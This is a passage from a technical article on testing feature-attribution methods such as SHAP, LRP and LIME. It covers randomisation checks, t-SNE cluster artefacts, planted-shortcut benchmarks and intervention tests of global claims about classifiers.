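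This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it responds to the later layers, because the networks compared could also differ in their early layers. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

A stronger defence comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, a group that includes several of LRP's developers. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants found more influential patches than the gradient methods did, although they did worse on the randomisation test. The researchers give several reasons for the mismatch:

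- Random noise gets an excellent result on the randomisation test, because two noisy heatmaps never look alike. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps gradient methods pass.
- If the early layers don't respond to part of an image, such as the surface of a lake, no change to the later layers can make that part matter. A faithful heatmap should leave it blank before and after.
- Some networks have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. Randomising one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, left its outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so the heatmaps should hardly have changed.
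- Strongly active neurons tend to keep dominating under random weights. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, then by their formula both groups contribute positively and the weaker one contributes more in at most about 3% of random draws.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to see whether randomisation has any effect. But their objections don't fully address the finding about cats and spaniels, because that comparison used a single trained network with no random weights. Some overlap between the two heatmaps is reasonable, since both classes rely on the same early layers, but it is hard to argue that nearly identical heatmaps explain why the network chose one class over the other.

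A later analysis presents the low sensitivity as a strength. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied averages of heatmaps over many altered copies of one image. For LRP-β, a family in which β = 0 is the $z^+$ rule and β = 1 is α2β1, they prove that the values lie in a range whose width is

$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\beta=0\\ 2^{\,n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} & \text{if }\beta>0\end{cases}$$

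for a network with $n$ layers. The size of the weights doesn't appear in this formula, as it does in the corresponding bound for gradients. The researchers call this robustness and say it explains LRP's low sensitivity to randomisation.

The bound explains only part of the similarity between heatmaps from random and learned weights. LRP-β divides each contribution by a total, so doubling all the weights in a layer changes nothing. But random weights also differ from learned ones in their pattern, and two very different heatmaps can both have values between 0 and 1. For β = 1 the bound is also very loose, at about 3 billion for 16 layers. The collapse to a single pattern is a better explanation.

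In their experiments, averages of 25 to 100 heatmaps stabilized much faster for LRP than for gradients, but most of the difference came from scale. After they rescaled the averages to the same overall size, two averages of squared gradients differed 2 to 5 times as much as two averages of LRP heatmaps with β = 0, and 0.9 to 2.2 times as much as two with β = 1. A stable average is useful, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, because heatmaps that ignore the later layers are likely to vary less anyway.

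### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Even with perfect attributions, the usual way of displaying them can mislead. An explanation may have hundreds of numbers, so analysts use t-SNE or a similar method, UMAP, to draw each explanation as a point in two dimensions. t-SNE first converts the distances between the original points into probabilities of being neighbours:

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\bigl(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\bigr)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\bigl(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\bigr)}.$$

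The scale $\sigma_i$ adjusts to how crowded the area around point $i$ is. t-SNE then arranges the points on the page so that similar probabilities, computed from their distances there, match the original ones as closely as possible.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance between points does not change t-SNE's output. t-SNE converts distances into similarities using a fraction, and the constant multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. Yet a large enough $C$ can make the clusters in the original data arbitrarily weak.

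Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 4 between points in different groups. The distances are 1 and 2, and the groups are easy to see. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance makes the distances 31.64 and 31.69, so all the points are almost equally far apart, but t-SNE draws the same picture. Giving each point its own extra dimension, in which it has the value $\sqrt{C/2}$ and all other points have zero, adds $C$ to every squared distance. Heatmaps with a lot of detail peculiar to each image may somewhat resemble such data.

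The silhouette score measures how distinct clusters are. If $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The score is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for barely separated ones. In the example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.0015. The theorem is that, for any dataset and any factor between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots and a silhouette score equal to the original's times that factor.

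In one demonstration with 100 points in 100 dimensions, t-SNE produced two clearly separate clusters with a silhouette score of 0.918, compared with 0.006 in the original data. If points in the same group really are slightly closer together, the plot exaggerates a real difference, but that difference can be too small to matter in practice. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equally distant points and obtained many completely different plots by changing the squared distances by at most about 1%.

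t-SNE also hides outliers, which matters in a search for rare strategies. However far one point lies from the rest, t-SNE can't show a gap of more than about three times the width of the main group, and in practice the gap is usually under a fifth of that width. In a sample of 5,050 card transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the others. Principal component analysis (PCA), which simply projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of them apart. A few predictions with very unusual explanations could disappear from a t-SNE plot in the same way.

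Bergam and his co-authors also cite earlier proofs that t-SNE does show clusters that are round and well separated in the original data. They add that t-SNE may be less affected by random noise because it ignores a constant added to every squared distance, and noise adds roughly the same amount to each. So a t-SNE plot can be useful for finding possible clusters, but the width of the gaps isn't evidence for them.

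Drawing the plot several times doesn't reliably reveal false clusters. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes some datasets whose clusters change from run to run, and others where the plot is extremely stable while it fits noise. Its example is an American genome study that used UMAP to plot people's DNA, coloured by self-reported race. The plot had well-defined clusters that were an artefact of UMAP, and readers couldn't have told this from the plot.

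Warnings like these haven't had much effect. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers and found that people often misuse these methods, for example by treating the distance between two clusters on the page as a measure of how different they are. From interviews, they concluded that this happens mainly because many users don't know enough about the methods, and that publishing more academic papers about the problem hasn't helped.

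### Word maps that show the embeddings

A plot can also show the wrong thing. Van der Linden and colleagues compared their formulas for ranking words partly by using t-SNE to plot the ten highest-ranked words for each of eight of the 20 newsgroups, coloured by group. They expected a better formula to produce more distinct clusters. The summed score gave clear clusters for hockey, baseball and space, but also clumps of common words and punctuation marks. The class-concentration formula gave distinct clusters for all eight groups.

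But t-SNE placed the words by their GloVe embeddings, which reflect how other texts use the words and stayed fixed during training. Two words for hockey equipment would therefore be close together on the map even if the classifier treated them in opposite ways. The explanations determined only which words appeared and their colours.

The classifier received the same embeddings as input, so it started with the same similarities between words, but what it learned to do with them had no effect on the distances. Any formula that picks words typical of a topic therefore does well on the maps, even one that ignores the classifier and counts which words are most typical of each newsgroup.

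van der Linden and colleagues may still be right about the formulas, since the class-concentration formula also did best in their deletion test on the newsgroups. To show how the classifier groups words, they could have placed each word by its average attribution for each of the 20 classes. Two words would then be close together if they were evidence for the same newsgroups.

### Controls for false clusters

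Four checks help to separate these sources, although none of them is conclusive.

| Control | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster the raw inputs | The same groups appear | The classifier may really use what distinguishes the groups |
| Randomise the classifier | The groups survive | Even random networks respond to some of the structure in images |
| Change the attribution method | The groups disappear | The second method may be the faulty one |
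| Measure clusters before drawing them | The separation is no better than in data without groups | Irrelevant features can hide real groups |

**Clustering the raw inputs** would reveal the two clumps at (2, 0) and (0, 2). But if the data also had 1,000 irrelevant features, each with a variance of 1, the average squared distance would be about 2,000 within a clump and 2,008 between clumps, so the raw data would seem to have no groups. The SHAP values would still form two perfect clusters because the classifier gives the irrelevant features zero weight. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the clusters came from the classifier.

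A stricter control is to fit a linear model to the classifier's scores and cluster that model's SHAP values. If the same groups appear, a single rule is enough to produce them. Simulations can avoid the problem by spreading the inputs evenly, as Lin and Fukuyama did. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* usefully colours a plot of the raw data by the clusters found in the SHAP values. On real data, though, a UMAP plot with no visible groups would be weak evidence that the inputs have none.

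**Randomising the classifier** means giving it random weights, computing the explanations again and checking whether the same inputs still group together. The inputs in the two clumps always do. Given the objections to randomisation tests, this check is useful for seeing whether the groups stay almost unchanged, but not for measuring exactly how much they change. A variant for LRP that takes less computation keeps the trained network and explains a different class for the same images. If the clusters are the same for "cat" and "spaniel", they don't show how the network recognises cats.

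**Changing the attribution method** works best when the new method is of a different kind, because similar methods such as α1β0 and α2β1 can collapse in the same way and then agree with each other. The choice of features also matters. When Lin and Fukuyama explained classifiers of handwritten digits pixel by pixel, SHAP values for a boosted-tree model with 96% accuracy separated the digits fairly well. For a convolutional network with 98% accuracy, only 5, 7, 8 and 9 formed their own clusters. Their explanation is that the network recognises strokes wherever they occur, so attributions for the same stroke fall on different pixels in different images. An accurate classifier can therefore lack clusters for some classes, and these missing clusters can be as misleading as false ones.

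An analyst can measure clusters before drawing them by running the clustering algorithm on the attributions themselves and using the plot only to display the result. Clustering algorithms find groups in almost any data, so the clusters' silhouette score needs a baseline, such as the score from clustering a single cloud of random points with the same averages and correlations as the attributions. PCA is a safer plot than t-SNE because projecting points onto a plane never increases the distance between them, so it can hide a gap but can't create one. Among maps that preserve neighbours, Jeon and colleagues find that densMAP and UMATO preserve distances better than t-SNE and UMAP.

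Lin and Fukuyama's study of Alzheimer's disease shows why such checks matter. They trained three models to classify people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's. In a UMAP plot, the boosted-tree model's SHAP values formed many subgroups within each class. The neural network's SHAP values formed one detached cluster of healthy people and a continuous band from mild impairment to Alzheimer's. When they coloured the network's plot by the tree model's subgroups, people from the same subgroup were still near each other, but there were no longer gaps between subgroups.

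The gaps may come from the tree model, whose score jumps when a test result crosses a threshold, or from UMAP, which Lin and Fukuyama warn tends to split data into too many clusters. The two models also learned from different patients, because the network needed complete data, which only 737 of the 2,422 people had. None of this suggests that the patients themselves fall into separate types.

Lin and Fukuyama nevertheless propose, only as a hypothesis, that two of the Alzheimer's subgroups might need different treatments. In one, an interview-based rating of dementia contributed more to the diagnosis (0.97 against 0.58), and in the other, a short memory and language test did (0.84 against 0.31). The clusters give this hypothesis little support. Both scores measure symptoms, and the model relying more on one than the other doesn't show that the disease has different causes or would respond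 to different treatments.

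## How can a global claim be tested on the classifier itself?

Some tests compare explanations with other explanations, such as repeating a summary on new inputs, switching to another attribution method, or explaining a network with random weights. A false explanation can pass these tests if the same fault recurs each time. For example, conditional SHAP credits "prize" in the toy spam filter no matter how many emails the analyst explains. To find such errors, the analyst has to change the classifier's inputs or internal activity and measure how its output changes, or try the attribution method on a classifier whose workings are already known.

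*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines a faithful attribution as one that predicts the effects of a specified set of changes within a specified tolerance. An analyst can hold a global claim to the same standard by turning it into a prediction of a change's effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that a single SHAP value can't reveal how a model behaves near an input, also proved that running the model enough times can. Suppose the output changes at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and some change of up to $\delta$ in the feature moves the output by at least $\epsilon$. Then $n$ random changes detect this with a probability of at least

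$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, each try has a 0.4 probability of success, so five tries have a 92% chance of at least one success. A feature with no effect never causes a false alarm. The number of runs needed rises exponentially when several features have to change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate it at roughly 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. The analyst also needs to know $L$, which is hard to establish for a large network.

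### Switching features off inside a language model

In the film-review experiment described earlier, Xie and Al-Moubayed explained a linear classifier and a small neural network, and measured effects in GPT-2 Small. They switched features off (ablation) and also steered 116 features, one at a time, by adding a set amount to each.

For the small neural network, they used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method that multiplies a feature's gradient by its distance from its average. The methods agreed with one another much better than they agreed with the effects of steering:

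| Quantities compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Importance according to two of the methods | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| Importance according to one method, and the size of the effect | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Sign according to one method, and the direction of the effect | −0.16 to −0.03 |

Agreement between the three methods is weak evidence that they are right, because all three compare each feature with its values in the same 100 background sentences. If those sentences are unusual, all three share the resulting error. An importance score based only on the network's weights, without the background sentences, had a correlation of at most 0.04 with any of the three methods.

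Some methods agree because they are the same calculation. For the linear classifier, the three methods give identical explanations by definition. Sarpong and Commey list other pairs that give the same results under certain conditions, such as DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients when the change in the input is small. They also argue that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because the methods define importance differently.

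Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared averaged SHAP values with each sentence's own. Only about 23 of the 116 features were active in a typical sentence, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. A sentence's own SHAP values reflect which features are active, which gave them a large but uninformative advantage. Among active features only, the results for the linear classifier were:

| | Sentence's own SHAP values | Averaged SHAP values |
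|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the size of the effect | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Correlation with its direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |

Averaging the SHAP values lost the direction of the effects but ranked their importance no worse. For a linear classifier, losing the direction was almost inevitable, because the explained sentences and the background sentences were random samples from the same collection. A feature's SHAP values then average to zero except for sampling error, whose sign is random. The error still tends to be larger for features that vary a lot or have a large weight, so its size carries some information about importance. The classifier's own weights predicted the direction of steering effects with a correlation of 0.41, while the averaged SHAP values had a correlation of −0.05. The negative figure in the table could be due to chance, because the same averages were used for all 100 sentences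 and any chance pattern in them would recur every time.

Xie and Al-Moubayed measured importance by the size of this signed mean. They didn't test the mean absolute attribution, which most bar charts show.

The experiment covers one task and one layer of a small language model from 2019. The results also varied a lot with the choice of features. For the linear classifier, the correlation between SHAP importance and the size of the effect was −0.08 in one random sample of 20 features but averaged 0.26 over ten such samples.

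A more serious limitation is that the study explained the classifiers but tested the language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to learn about the language model. But switching off a feature lowers the linear classifier's score by exactly the feature's weight times its activity, and a sentence's SHAP values closely approximate this drop. At least for that classifier, the low correlations mainly show that a classifier trained on a model's features can use them differently from the model. An auditor should measure effects on the same classifier that the attributions explain.

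They also edited sentences so that they knew what caused the change. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP values separated the features whose activity changed from those whose activity didn't with a score of 0.79, where guessing scores 0.5. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion causes small, hard-to-detect changes in many features. But averaged SHAP values, which are the same for every sentence, also scored 0.79 on the additions. The added clauses all had the same form, so they may have changed the same features each time.

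### Classifiers with known answers

A cleaner way to test an attribution method is to apply it to a model whose correct attributions are known. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) did this in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* They used models that add up separate terms, such as $x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)$, because each term's contribution to an output can be computed exactly. When a term involved two features, they compared its contribution with the sum of the two features' attributions.

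The test used 2,000 generated formulas of this kind and additive models trained on real data. SHAP was the most accurate of five methods. On three tabular datasets, its average error was at most 0.003, on a scale where 0 means the attributions are in the right proportions. LIME's error ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. All the methods became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew.

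Exact interventional SHAP always passes this test because the SHAP values of the features in a term add up to that term's difference from its average. Any errors therefore come from estimating the values. In the card-payment example, the SHAP values for a matching payment are ½ and ½, which add up to 1 as they should, even though their signed mean and effect curve are misleading. The test measures how well software computes local explanations, but not what happens when an analyst summarises them.

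Another approach is to plant a shortcut feature in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes and counted how many it reassigned to the class trained with the shortcut. They considered a classifier to rely on the shortcut if it reassigned more than 85% of these images, and to be normal if it reassigned less than 10%.

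Heatmaps highlighted the tag for classifiers that relied on it, but also for normal ones. Their similarity to a heatmap that highlights only the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for classifiers that relied on it and from 0.41 to 0.81 for those that didn't, where 1 is a perfect match. No method reliably revealed the blur. In a study with 200 people, participants who didn't know which shortcuts to look for failed to reject the faulty classifiers, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

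Adebayo and colleagues explained images without the shortcut and concluded that attributions don't reveal shortcuts unknown to the analyst, but a heatmap can't highlight a shortcut that isn't in the image. An analyst who summarises explanations of the training images would include images with the shortcut, which is how SpRAy could find the copyright tag on horse photographs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts.

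Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, had already planted shortcuts in text classifiers. In some datasets a single invented word determined the label, and in others the order of two such words did. The classifiers labelled almost all texts with a planted shortcut correctly, while classifiers trained on the original data got only 50% right, so the first group must have used the shortcut. The table shows the share of the top-ranked words that were the planted ones, for short film reviews:

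| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words in order | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

An attribution method that works on one classifier can fail on another. Before trusting a word list, an analyst could plant a shortcut in a copy of the training data, train the same kind of classifier on it and check whether the method finds the shortcut.

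### Newer tests with planted features

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews, which are harder to notice than invented words or hospital tags. They inserted one of two actors' names into 0.3% of the training reviews, using one name only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Replacing the original actor in positive test reviews with the one from the negative training reviews reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%. The opposite substitution in negative test reviews reduced it from 70% to 33%.

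Eshuijs and colleagues then traced the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. Switching off these heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 percentage points to 6. The evidence that the classifier relied on the names is strong, because changing the input and switching off the heads led to the same conclusion.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests a global average directly. It adds a coloured block that identifies the class to different proportions of the training images, from none to all, and trains a separate classifier for each proportion. Classifiers that rely more on the block do worse on images without it. If attributions are faithful, the average size of the attributions to real content should fall too. With the paper's own method, the correlation between that average and accuracy was 0.85 on photographs of faces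 and 0.82 on everyday scenes. This is good evidence for using the average to compare classifiers, but it doesn't test whether the average ranks the features of one classifier correctly.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) searches classifiers that use both an image and a text for shortcuts the analyst may not know about. It computes how much of each prediction comes from the image, the text and their interaction, and flags predictions that differ from the usual pattern. The method flagged every prediction that followed a planted image shortcut and 74% of those that followed a text shortcut, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81% of the text cases but wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal inputs. These rates are rough because each group contained at most 15 inputs. The method would miss a shortcut present in most inputs, because relying on it would then be the usual pattern.

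In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) test global rankings of broader concepts, such as a job applicant's education. They specify how the concepts influence one another, and GPT-4o writes a text from each set of concept values. To change one concept, they work out which others would change as a result, and GPT-4o writes the text again with the same outline and details about the writer. They use the resulting change in the classifier's output as the correct answer when testing explanation methods.

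In a comparison of the three concepts each method ranked as most important with the correct three in selected cases, every method missed at least one. In a task about violence against nurses, a version of SHAP for concepts found only one of the three.

Their correct answers suit some claims better than others. In their model of hiring, gender influences education, so changing an applicant's gender can also change the education described in the text. A classifier that uses education and ignores gender would still show an effect of gender. That effect is the right answer to how the classifier would treat applicants of another gender, but not to whether it uses the words that reveal gender.

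### Checking a claim about one word

Suppose a classifier sorts customers' messages into complaints and other messages. In a summary of SHAP values, "refund" ranks first for complaints, with an average of 0.30 over 25 messages. The analyst wants to claim that the classifier relies on "refund" for complaints.

The analyst first needs to specify what the claim means and where it applies. It could mean that "refund" is enough for the classifier to label a message a complaint, or that the classifier would not label the message a complaint without it. Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of faithfulness differ in which comparisons they make, what they count as a good result and how they combine the results. The analyst could settle all three by writing: "In at least three quarters of messages that contain 'refund', replacing it with another suitable noun lowers the probability of a complaint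 by at least 0.1." Writing this before looking at more data exposes claims that are too vague to be proved false, and makes it harder to adjust the claim to fit the results.

Next, the analyst computes SHAP values for 400 new messages that contain the word, including ones that the classifier gets wrong. The average falls to 0.22. Some drop is normal, because when a word ranks first among thousands, chance has often raised its average in the first sample. This check catches patterns that arose by chance in that sample, but not faults in SHAP, since the new values come from the same method.

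The average may also hide opposite effects, so the analyst sorts the 400 messages by the weight of "refund" and reads those with the lowest weights. 80 of them contain phrases such as "no refund needed", so the analyst narrows the claim to messages that ask for a refund. This check detects effects that cancel out in the average and effects that depend on context. A range, reported with its validity and sharpness, would describe both better than an average does.

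So far, the analyst has only examined attributions. In the fourth check, the analyst changes the messages, for example from "I'd like a refund for the blue one" to "I'd like a receipt for the blue one", and runs the classifier again. A natural replacement avoids the ungrammatical texts that make deletion curves hard to interpret. As a control, the analyst also replaces an unrelated noun in each message.

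| Messages | Number | Average SHAP value of "refund" | Average fall after replacing "refund" | Average fall after replacing another noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a refund | 320 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| "No refund needed" and similar | 80 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All | 400 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The probability of a complaint falls by at least 0.1 in 260 messages, all of which ask for a refund. These are 81% of the messages that ask for a refund, so the narrowed claim passes. The original claim fails because they are only 65% of all 400 messages. This check catches attributions that are false of the classifier, such as credit for a word that the classifier doesn't use but that tends to occur alongside words it does.

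Replacing "refund" with "receipt" may mislead because "receipt" may itself be evidence against a complaint, so the analyst should try several nouns. If a message also says "money back", replacing "refund" alone may change nothing even though the classifier uses the word, so the analyst should replace both. The claim could also mean that "refund" is enough on its own for the classifier to label a message a complaint, which the analyst could test by adding a request for a refund to ordinary messages.

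A language model can write the edits, but someone has to check them. When Toker and colleagues used edits written by language models as explanations, the effects of two changes came out in the right order only 49% of the time. This may be partly because the correct answers in that test included knock-on changes to other concepts.

Finally, the analyst repeats the summary with another method, preferably one that hides words differently and uses different background data. If LIME also puts "refund" first, that adds little evidence, but if it puts "still" and "waiting" first, the analyst should replace those words in the same way. Testing "refund" alone would never reveal that the summary left out an important word because of a peculiarity of SHAP. If replacing "still" lowers the probability by 0.25, the classifier does rely on "refund", but "refund" should not have been first in the summary.
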